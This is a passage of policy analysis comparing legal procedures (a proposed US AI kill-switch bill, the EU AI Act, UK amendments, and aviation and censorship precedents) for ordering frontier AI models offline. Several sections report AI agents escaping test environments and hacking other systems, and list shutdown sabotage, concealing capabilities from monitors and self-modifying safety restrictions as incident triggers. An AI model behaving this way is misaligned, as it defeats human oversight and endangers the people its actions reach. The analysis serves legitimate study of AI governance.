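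In-house decisions are also hard to correct. When the SEC decided a case itself, it could admit second-hand evidence that a federal court would exclude, and a reviewing court had to accept its findings of fact if the record sufficiently supported them. This deference is reasonable if the agency was impartial and knew more than the judges, but if the officials had a grudge, it makes their mistakes harder to overturn.

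A legislature could keep most of the expertise and remove some of the danger by having the testers explain their results in open proceedings, where the developer can question them, and giving the decision to a separate panel with its own technical staff. For deletion orders, there is little reason not to go further and send the case to an outside judge. Once the model is offline, a few weeks of review would not sacrifice the speed that justified the agency's power.

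### An agency that has to sue

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, sets out another arrangement as one of several options for the US government. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, to train a model and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish their own risk assessments and have an independent evaluator review them. The assessments would cover biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of research that could make the other dangers worse.

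The government agency could seek a remedy for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from a deployed model, even with its safeguards.

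The remedies would be fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. They would not include deletion. Under the court-enforcement option, the agency could obtain these remedies only by suing. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it might first impose a provisional measure that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

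Another proposed safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. This would stop an official from declaring a model dangerous without outside support, but it could also block a justified order. Suppose a government laboratory discovers that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and the evaluator missed it. The agency could not rely on the laboratory's finding alone, and might have to argue, perhaps falsely, that the evaluator had too little time or access. Letting the agency send its evidence to a second evaluator, with a short deadline, would fix much of this problem.

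The proposal also gives evaluators a lot of power, because their conclusion can decide whether the agency has a case. A company allowed to pick its own evaluator could in practice choose who decides whether the agency may sue it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones in high-stakes cases.

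The equal-treatment rule would require the agency to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. The agency could not favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to the developer's evaluation record or its models' dangerous capabilities. It could not, for example, suspend a model because its developer had criticised the government or insisted on certain contract terms. Applying the rule would take skill, because two models with similar average scores can differ on the one task that matters. Hoefer doubts that agencies know enough about the world's models to judge what a new one adds, and expects them to drift towards the simpler capability standard.

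Anthropic is an interested party. It would be one of the few companies covered, and by June the Pentagon had already excluded it in a process with none of these protections. It would benefit from limits on an agency's discretion, and it may be able to bear the costs of compliance more easily than a competitor that does less testing. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a power to block dangerous models that goes beyond existing law and the bills then before Congress, and the government could use that power against Anthropic's own products. That makes the proposal more credible, though the details still need scrutiny from people with less at stake.

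### The European Commission as investigator and judge

The EU gives more of this work to one institution. The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and its AI Office investigates. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the enforcement process. The office can first demand documents under Article 91, in a request that must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the documents are not enough, it can test the model under Article 92, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the source code. The Commission can then request measures under Article 93 and fine a developer that does not comply.

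The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting measures. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the European Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle without a finding that they broke the law. The company then knows what it must do, but the case ends before anybody has tested the Commission's evidence.

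EU law sets out the right to be heard more clearly than American export law does. Article 94 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extends an existing product safety rule to developers of general-purpose models, with any necessary adjustments. That rule, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires the authority to state the "exact grounds" for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it decides, unless the matter is too urgent, in which case it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Anthropic had one afternoon in June to answer the Commerce Department, whereas the European rule would normally have given it two weeks and the reasons for the decision.

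These articles do not separate the officials who investigate from those who decide. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, so a developer has to persuade the institution that accused it. European law relies mainly on the courts to correct the Commission's decisions. A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can only annul a recall, not redesign it. On complex technical questions, they have traditionally looked mainly for clear errors. The word "request" in Article 93 may also make it harder to get a court to review the Commission's action, because EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects, though a request that the Commission can enforce with a fine probably qualifies.

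National authorities enforce most of the rest of the AI Act, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* notes. Under Article 79, an authority that considers an AI system dangerous investigates and tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not, the authority can ban the system provisionally within the country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified throughout the EU. If one does, the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the measure was justified, normally within six months. Article 80 lets the authority check whether a company has wrongly classified a high-risk system as low-risk.

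Under this procedure, a national ban is reviewed by a body that did not start the case, a safeguard that general-purpose models lack. But the company cannot trigger the Commission's review itself, and its product stays off the national market in the meantime. The procedure will not get much use against high-risk systems for some time, because the EU has postponed the main duties for those systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

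The Commission's first uses of its powers over general-purpose models since August seem to be investigative. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research, so the first major court case may concern whether it has that authority.

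Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team has more difficulty assigning different people to investigate and to decide. It may also accept a developer's assurances because it cannot check them.

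### Too much power, or too little

Some critics distrust any government power over releases. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argued after the June order that such a tool would remain available to every later administration, against any company "that becomes inconvenient". It noted that all software has flaws, so officials could always find a reason to act. It also thought sudden shutdowns would encourage other countries to build their own AI systems instead of relying on American ones. R Street wants durable, predictable frameworks, but someone who shares its fears could reasonably conclude that the government should have no power to block a model.

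That conclusion overlooks the powers officials already have, including the export controls they used in June. Refusing to create a narrower power with an independent judge would leave those broader ones in place. It would also leave no good way to respond to a model that was about to help somebody cause mass deaths. The critics' case is much stronger against a power without published criteria than against one whose use a court must approve.

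Others will find court enforcement too weak. Hoefer points out that nobody can reverse the spread of a dangerous capability, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. He was writing about standards of proof in general, but the point applies to lawsuits too, because a developer could publish a model's weights while the agency was still preparing its case. The agency also may not control whether the case goes ahead. The Congressional Research Service notes that many agencies depend on the Justice Department to sue for them, and the department can decline because of limited resources or different priorities. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency sue through its own lawyers.

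A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, so speed is less of an obstacle than evidence. An agency with an alarming but uncertain test result might fail to convince a judge on the first day, even though waiting a week could be disastrous. Anthropic's option of a provisional measure deals with this fairly well for a suspension. It would not work for deletion, so there the agency should have to win its case first.

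## Time limits for emergency orders

An order that takes effect before anyone has heard the developer needs two time limits: one on how soon somebody must rule on the developer's objections, and one on how long the order can last without fresh approval. How short they should be depends on how quickly the danger grows and how much harm a mistaken order does each day.

### What an hour or a week can cost

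Some software failures do most of their damage before a government could hear about them. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, infected about 90 percent of vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. On 1 August 2012 faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital flooded stock exchanges with unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case involved a modern AI model, but a model that acts through software could do harm just as fast. An emergency order would come too late, so protection has to come from automatic controls that the developer installs beforehand.

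Other incidents take days to understand. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, reported a break-in. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI announced a week later that the cause was its own GPT-5.6 Sol model working with a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the two models' hacking abilities. They escaped the test environment and reached the internet, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). During that week, even officials with unlimited emergency powers would not have known which model to switch off unless OpenAI had told them. A duty to report incidents quickly may therefore save more time than a shorter hearing would.

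Suppose criminals using a hosted model have broken into ten organisations, the number doubles every day, and each break-in costs $1 million. Waiting one more hour adds about $300,000 of damage, waiting 48 hours adds $30 million, and waiting a week adds $1.27 billion. An agency could easily justify an hour's phone call with the developer before issuing an order, might justify waiting two days for a written reply, and could not justify waiting a week. If the number doubled every hour, the agency would have to issue the order first and hear from the developer afterwards.

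Correcting a mistaken order slowly also does harm. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that OpenAI's tools had helped find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs 70 percent of websites. A mistaken suspension of the models behind those tools could have delayed the discovery.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

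The *AI Kill Switch Act* would create an emergency procedure specifically for AI. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

If "it" in the revenue test means a particular model, the Act would not have covered Claude Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest, because that model came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. A court might instead read the test to include revenue from a company's earlier models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also settle the question, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

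Covered companies would have to remain able to stop a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. That is slow for a law about emergencies, since break-ins that double daily would increase more than 32,000-fold in that time.

When writing these rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated scheme that runs from slowing a model to shutting it down, with steps in between that include limiting its computing power and disabling a single capability. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An emergency order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Before issuing one, the Secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement.

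A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records of how the model ran. It must also warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance by audit or inspection. The preservation duty is probably the bill's best safeguard, because it keeps the evidence as well as the model.

A company that defies an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That might not deter a company that would lose $50 million a day by obeying. The Secretary can also ask the attorney general to sue for a court order, which would be harder to treat as a business expense because violating it could be punished as contempt.

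### An incident must already have happened

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
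- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only when describing the graduated controls that companies might have to build. Such a risk does not allow the Secretary to order anything. The requirement protects developers from orders based on speculation and gives a reviewing court a definite fact to check.

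But the list covers dangerous behaviour by a model much better than dangerous uses of one. A laboratory's discovery that a model can help design a pathogen is not a covered incident. A jailbreak found by researchers does not count either, so the Act would not have authorised the June order against Fable 5, although Lieu cited that order in support of the bill.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could answer that the test exclusion no longer applied, because the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment", and the models had left it. That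 argument seems sound, but it does not make the bill apply to an unreleased model.

The list may also be too broad in one respect. A loss of control can include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting. Suppose a military operator tells a model to select targets and the model refuses, as its developer trained it to. A hostile official could call the refusal a loss of control, so the bill should exclude refusals that follow a developer's published policy.

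Congress could also allow emergency orders when an outside test confirms a specific and imminent danger. A test result would be weaker evidence than an actual incident, so such an order should last only a few days unless a judge extends it.

### Forty-eight hours, five days and 60 days

The company has 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The model stays off during that time because the request does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not answer by the deadline, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

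On paper this is fast, because a developer under the Act would know the Secretary's answer within a week. The bank president in *FDIC v. Mallen* could wait 90 days for a decision, and in June Anthropic had no date by which to expect one.

However, the official who issued the order would also answer the request, and in both cases the Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Treating silence as refusal stops officials from blocking a lawsuit by never deciding, but it also lets them reject a strong technical objection without explaining why. A better rule would send an unanswered request straight to a judge while the order stays in force.

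The bill does not require the Secretary to give the company reasons or evidence. The Secretary must send Congress a report that includes the determination behind the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. A company could therefore have only 48 hours to answer a case it has never seen. The bill also gives the company no right to a second request if its engineers find a crucial log on the third day.

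The 60-day limit applies to the company, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's expedited challenge to the Pentagon. The company could ask for a stay in the meantime under the usual test, but judges have no deadline for ruling on that request either. The order has no expiry date and lasts until the Secretary lifts it or a court cancels it. The bill does not list what a company must do to get it lifted.

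In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, so a second attempt would have an influential sponsor.

### Outside review of aviation emergencies

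American aviation law uses the same three numbers quite differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency best known for investigating crashes. An appeal normally puts the FAA's order on hold, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once.

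The holder then has 48 hours to ask the board to review the claim of urgency, and the board has five days to rule. If it finds no emergency, the stay returns and the holder can keep flying during the appeal. Either way, the board must decide an emergency appeal within 60 days.

| Time limit | *AI Kill Switch Act* | Aviation emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | To ask the Secretary to reconsider | To ask an outside board to review the urgency |
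| Five days | For the Secretary to answer; silence means refusal | For the board to rule on the urgency |
| 60 days | For the company to file in court | For the board to decide the whole appeal |

In aviation, these deadlines are useful because each one leads to a ruling by somebody outside the FAA. The bill leaves out this outside ruling, whether or not its figures were copied from aviation.

Congress added the review of urgency in 2000. Before then, a pilot could contest the charges before the board but had no quick way to challenge the FAA's claim that they were urgent. Pilots' groups had campaigned for the review partly because of Bob Hoover, a celebrated air-show pilot. After FAA inspectors questioned his fitness to fly, he lost his medical certificate in the early 1990s and did not get it back until 1995.

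Urgency is a much narrower question than guilt. A judge at the board asks whether letting the holder fly for up to 60 more days would probably endanger safety, and can answer without deciding every disputed fact. In a case about an AI model, a judge could similarly ask what is likely to go wrong while the case continues if the developer has already blocked the dangerous function.

The review is fairly deferential to the FAA. The board's rules long required its judges to assume that the FAA's factual allegations were true, so a pilot who simply denied them could not win at this stage. Since a 2012 revision, both sides can submit evidence about the urgency. The board does not seem to publish a regular success rate, but aviation lawyers generally say that pilots rarely win. This could mean that the FAA declares emergencies carefully or that the judges are too reluctant to disagree with it. The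 review may also discourage the FAA from declaring emergencies on weak grounds, which a success rate can't measure.

Emergency orders are easier to review when they concern a pilot's certificate than when they concern a leading AI model. If the board makes a mistake, one dangerous pilot or airline flies for a few weeks, but a mistake about a model could affect millions of people. The board also has decades of experience with flying, while no comparable body outside the Department of Homeland Security has tested every major AI model. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, comes closest, and could advise a judge on Homeland Security's orders but not on the Commerce Department's own.

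### The British last-resort clause

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from several parties proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would have allowed later regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems that those centres make available to many people or to essential services.

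The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. This trigger comes earlier than the American bill's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million, because the catastrophe need not have happened yet. But it covers only attacks on networks, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone design a pathogen.

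Within seven days, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take steps to arrange a debate. The American bill lacks this useful deadline, but a debate is a poor way to decide whether a particular log file is genuine. A data centre could reopen only after a post-mortem that explains the incident and sets out measures to prevent another.

The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and award compensation, but the clause sets no deadline for it to act. The clause also ties the rights to written notice and court relief to the powers for preventing offences, such as the power to close premises, and does not clearly extend those rights to the original shutdown direction. An operator could probably still seek ordinary judicial review, but an emergency law should make that clear.

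MPs debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited that order as a reason to worry about British dependence on foreign suppliers (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The bill went to the House of Lords without the clause.

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed the clause again in Grand Committee. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), applies to AI providers as well as data centres and allows prison sentences of up to two years for breaking the regulations. The duty to give operators notice now refers to the subsection on prison sentences, apparently by mistake. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) starts at clause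 37, well past the place where the new clause would have gone, and nothing suggests that the committee adopted it.

The government proposed its own clause on 19 October. According to Smith, it would let officials inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers too late for proper scrutiny. The powers could still help in a later emergency, because officials who already understand a model need less time to judge a report about it.

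### Deadlines from film censorship

The procedures described so far all leave it to the company to challenge an order. American free-speech law sometimes puts that burden on the government instead. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to state censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, was convicted of showing a film without submitting it, even though the state agreed that the censors would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction because the procedure gave censors too much power to suppress films by delay.

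Justice William Brennan's opinion required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period, and either grant a licence or go to court to stop the film. The censor also had to prove that the law did not protect the film. Any restraint before the court ruled could only preserve the existing situation, and only for the shortest fixed period that allowed a sound decision. The court also had to decide promptly. Brennan reasoned that because a censor's job is to censor, they may be less responsive than a court to free speech.

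The Court did not set exact time limits, but it pointed to a New York procedure that required a trial within one day of the parties' written pleadings and a decision within two days of the trial's end. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), it did set limits for customs seizures of allegedly obscene material. The government had 14 days to start a court case, and the trial court had another 60 to finish it.

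Whether these safeguards apply to an AI model depends first on whether its release counts as speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because they are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine rather than express ideas between people. They think it probably does protect the algorithms engineers write to train a model and the text people produce with one. Although they support restrictions on dangerous AI, they advise lawmakers to assume strong First Amendment protection and write these safeguards into any licensing law.

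The closest precedent is an export control case, in which the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the program's source code was protected expression and that the licensing system lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials could refer an application to the president, who faced no time limit, and applicants had no adequate review in court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and no final ruling followed. The decision is therefore not binding, but its reasoning would have fitted the June 2026 letter, which came from the same export system and applied "until further notice".

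A court that treated a model as speech might still not require every safeguard. If a licensing rule applies regardless of what a speaker wants to say, as with a permit for any large event in a park, the government does not have to go to court to defend each refusal. But testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires reading its answers, so Mark and Scher warn that a court could decide that a rule based on such tests targets content. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the leading opinion also did not require the city to go to court each time it refused a licence to an adult business, partly because the owner had a strong incentive to sue. A large AI developer would have at least as strong an incentive.

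The Constitution therefore probably doesn't require the government to sue within days of suspending a model. A legislature could still require it to. That rule suits suspensions fairly well, because the government has usually collected its evidence before it acts, and each day of delay harms the developer.

### Five procedures and one incident

The table compares these procedures with a simple expiry clause. *Freedman* itself fixes no number of days, so the fourth row uses illustrative ones.

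| Procedure | Who must start the review | Who rules first | Deadline for that ruling | When the order ends if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Kill Switch Act* | Developer, within 48 hours | The same Secretary | Five days | Never |
| Aviation emergency | Certificate holder, within 48 hours | An outside board | Five days on urgency, 60 on the appeal | Never, unless the order has a set length |
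| British clause | Operator | High Court | None | Never |
| *Freedman* rule | Government, within 72 hours | A court | Seven days after the government sues | After 72 hours |
| Expiry clause | Government | A judge | 14 days after the order | After 14 days |

Suppose a security company calls the agency at hour 0 to report that a hosted model, working inside a customer's automated assistant, has broken into three hospital networks. At hour 3 the developer closes that customer's account and the attacks stop. At hour 6 the agency orders a complete shutdown because it fears that the model acted on its own and could do the same from other accounts. All five procedures allow the order if the agency's belief is reasonable.

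By hour 30, the developer has logs showing that one of the customer's employees told the assistant to break in, and that no other account did anything similar. The shutdown was a mistake that is costing the developer and its customers $15 million a day. The developer files its objections immediately.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 54 | The time for a first request runs out under the *AI Kill Switch Act* and the aviation rule |
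| 78 | Under the *Freedman* rule, the government must have sued or the order lapses |
| 150 | The Secretary's answer is due under the Act; the outside board's ruling on urgency is due under the aviation rule |
| 174 | The British minister's report to Parliament is due |
| 246 | Under the *Freedman* rule, the court must have ruled if the government sued at the last moment |
| 342 | Under the expiry clause, the order ends unless a judge has renewed it |
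| 1,446 | The time to file in the D.C. Circuit runs out under the Act |
| 1,470 | The outside board must have decided the whole appeal under the aviation rule |

Under the *Freedman* rule, an agency that reads the logs would probably not sue, and the model would return by hour 78, after losses of $45 million. Under the aviation rule, the board could restore it by hour 150, after losses of $90 million. A Secretary acting under the *AI Kill Switch Act* could restore it just as quickly, but would have to admit the mistake. If the Secretary did nothing and the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on a stay, as it did with Anthropic, the model would be off for 29 days and losses would reach $435 million.

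The British result is the hardest to predict. A High Court judge can hear an urgent case within hours, but the clause does not require this, and the post-mortem might delay the model's return even after the developer had proved its case. With only the expiry clause, correcting the mistake would take 14 days and cost $210 million. The clause limits how long a mistake can last if it is forgotten, but it is a slow way to correct an obvious one.

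Now suppose instead that the logs show the model began the attack without any instruction, and that thousands of other customers use it in the same way. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the model would stay off without further work by the agency. The aviation board would probably confirm the emergency, though this would take some staff time. Under the *Freedman* rule, the same few engineers would have to investigate the attack and help prepare a lawsuit within 72 hours. If they missed the deadline, a dangerous model could return to use on the fourth day.

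### Letting an order expire

The main argument against expiry clauses is that a dangerous system could return to operation simply because the order ran out. An agency can miss a deadline because it is short of staff, or a judge can wrongly refuse to extend the order. Leaving an order in force indefinitely has a less visible danger, which is that officials have little reason to reopen a decision that nobody forces them to review.

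Suppose that when an emergency order reaches its fourteenth day, there is a 60 percent chance that the model is still dangerous and a 40 percent chance that it is safe. Without an expiry date, a safe model has a 50 percent chance of staying off for another 60 days, at a loss of $15 million a day, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 60 × $15 million, or $180 million. With an expiry date, a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of returning by mistake and doing $3 billion of harm before the agency can issue a new order, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.02 × $3 billion, or $36 million.

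On these figures, expiry is better unless the chance of a mistaken return exceeds 10 percent or a returning model would do more than $15 billion of harm. The expected harm from a small chance of a pandemic could easily exceed that, so the worst cases need something safer than a simple return.

One answer is to narrow the order when it expires, so that the dangerous function stays blocked or only vetted users have access. Lutnick did something similar on 26 June when he allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, so a developer can carry out such a step. Another is to extend the order automatically for up to seven days when the agency applies for renewal, so that a dangerous model is not released just because the court is too busy to rule in time.

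Somebody other than the official who issued an emergency order must decide whether to renew it. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. By contrast, a temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same length if there is good reason, but a longer restraint requires a hearing or the other side's consent. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, provisional measures would similarly lapse without court approval.

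Some repairs take much longer than 14 days. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and lifted the order 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the aircraft's software and airlines had new pilot training. The order had no expiry date, and returning the aircraft to service on a fixed day would have been reckless. If the order had lasted 14 days at a time, the FAA would have had to renew it 43 times. With a first period of 14 days, a second of 60 and later periods of 180, five renewals would have been enough, which seems reasonable for an order of that importance.

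An expiry date also gives a developer a reason to delay. The developer could withhold test access for two weeks and then object that the agency has no new evidence. The time limit should therefore stop running while the developer refuses a reasonable request for access, and a judge should settle any dispute about what is reasonable.

An order against publishing a model's weights should stay in force until a judge rules, rather than expire on a set date. Otherwise the developer could publish the weights as soon as the order expired, and publication can't be reversed. The judge should have a firm deadline for ruling. If the agency causes a delay, the judge can make it pay the developer's legal costs, which puts pressure on officials without releasing the weights.

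## Losses to users and others, and repair after a mistaken order

Deadlines shorten a mistaken order, but they do not compensate anyone for losses while it was in force. Many of those losses fall on people other than the developer, and these people may not learn of the order until their software stops working.

### Who else loses a model

A shutdown harms customers first. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes one of them, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the June order would have covered them even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was still evaluating the models and was among those best able to resolve the safety doubts behind the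 order.

Essential services can lose more than money when a model is shut down. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning of "far reaching consequences" for hospitals, energy providers and banks in Europe and the UK. Fable 5 had been public for only three days before its shutdown, so few hospitals can have depended on it. The warning is much more serious for a model that a hospital has used in its appointment system for two years, because staff may have forgotten how to work without it.

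Some people benefit from a model without using it, such as the depositors of a bank whose security team uses it to find flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter against the restrictions by 16 June. Edgard Capdevielle, who heads the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders are "bound by policy" and attackers are not. His argument depends on attackers already having models nearly as good as Fable 5, in which case a suspension weakens only the defenders. But if some attackers also relied on Fable 5, the shutdown took a tool from both sides, and its net effect is harder to judge.

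### Sparing the users who need it most

An order can exempt critical users. When Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" were the first to regain Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). He could have exempted similar users in his first letter, although he may have wanted better safeguards before trusting anyone with the model.

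Suppose a suspension costs customers $10 million a day, including $6 million for hospitals and utilities. If those users account for 1 percent of the risk of misuse, exempting them avoids 60 percent of the loss and gives up 1 percent of the protection. The exemption would give attackers a new reason to steal a hospital's password, so it should come with stricter login checks.

Exemptions work only if the developer knows who its users are. *The Off Switch*, an article by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, points out that Anthropic had to shut everyone out because it did not collect its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks. Asking hundreds of millions of people for their passports would be a heavy burden to impose for a rare emergency. An agency could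 instead require, in advance, a much smaller register of the hospitals, utilities and emergency services that use a model.

A wind-down gives customers time to move. After the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, it issued a 90-day licence for maintaining existing networks and phones, then renewed it until August 2020. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers got no such period, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026). A wind-down suits a danger that grows slowly, but it is a bad response to a working jailbreak because criminals would know how long they had left to use it.

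The easiest protection is often an earlier model. Anthropic confirmed in its 12 June statement that its other models would stay available, so most customers could fall back on one of them. But software tuned to one model can behave badly with another, and the older model may not be good enough for the task. A hospital that relies on a model should therefore test its fallback before an emergency, and the developer should keep the previous version ready to run.

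### Whether these people can be heard

The Constitution gives customers little protection. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a Philadelphia nursing home's right to receive Medicare and Medicaid payments, which meant many residents would have to move. The residents argued that moving could endanger their health and asked for a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and had harmed them only indirectly. A hospital that loses a model because of an order against its developer is in a similar position.

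An agency can still choose to hear from users. An emergency order could invite those with critical needs to submit a one-page exemption request and promise them an answer within 24 hours. In court, customers can support the developer with sworn statements or a friend-of-the-court brief, which may affect how a judge sees the public interest. The agency's lawyers speak for people the model might harm, but if the agency decides not to act, those people usually have no one to speak for them.

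### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and block its enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 export control statute, an older statute on economic emergencies and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

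Because export controls are exempt from the APA, Legion would probably have had to show a plain violation of a clear statutory command to win these claims. It also relied on a ban on controlling "informational materials", but as Harvard Law Review explained, that ban limits the emergency statute, while Lutnick had cited the export control statute. Legion's best argument was probably that using a hosted model is not an export.

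The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company cannot regain ground it loses to competitors during a suspension. A judge might have doubted that the harm was existential, because Legion was still building the three-day-old model into its products and Anthropic's older models still worked.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, apparently before any judge had ruled on its claims. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question that remains open.

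### Who is allowed to sue

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a real injury, be able to trace it to the defendant's conduct, and be likely to benefit from a favourable ruling. Legion had lost access to a model, but Lutnick had addressed his order to Anthropic. The complaint therefore stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed the government.

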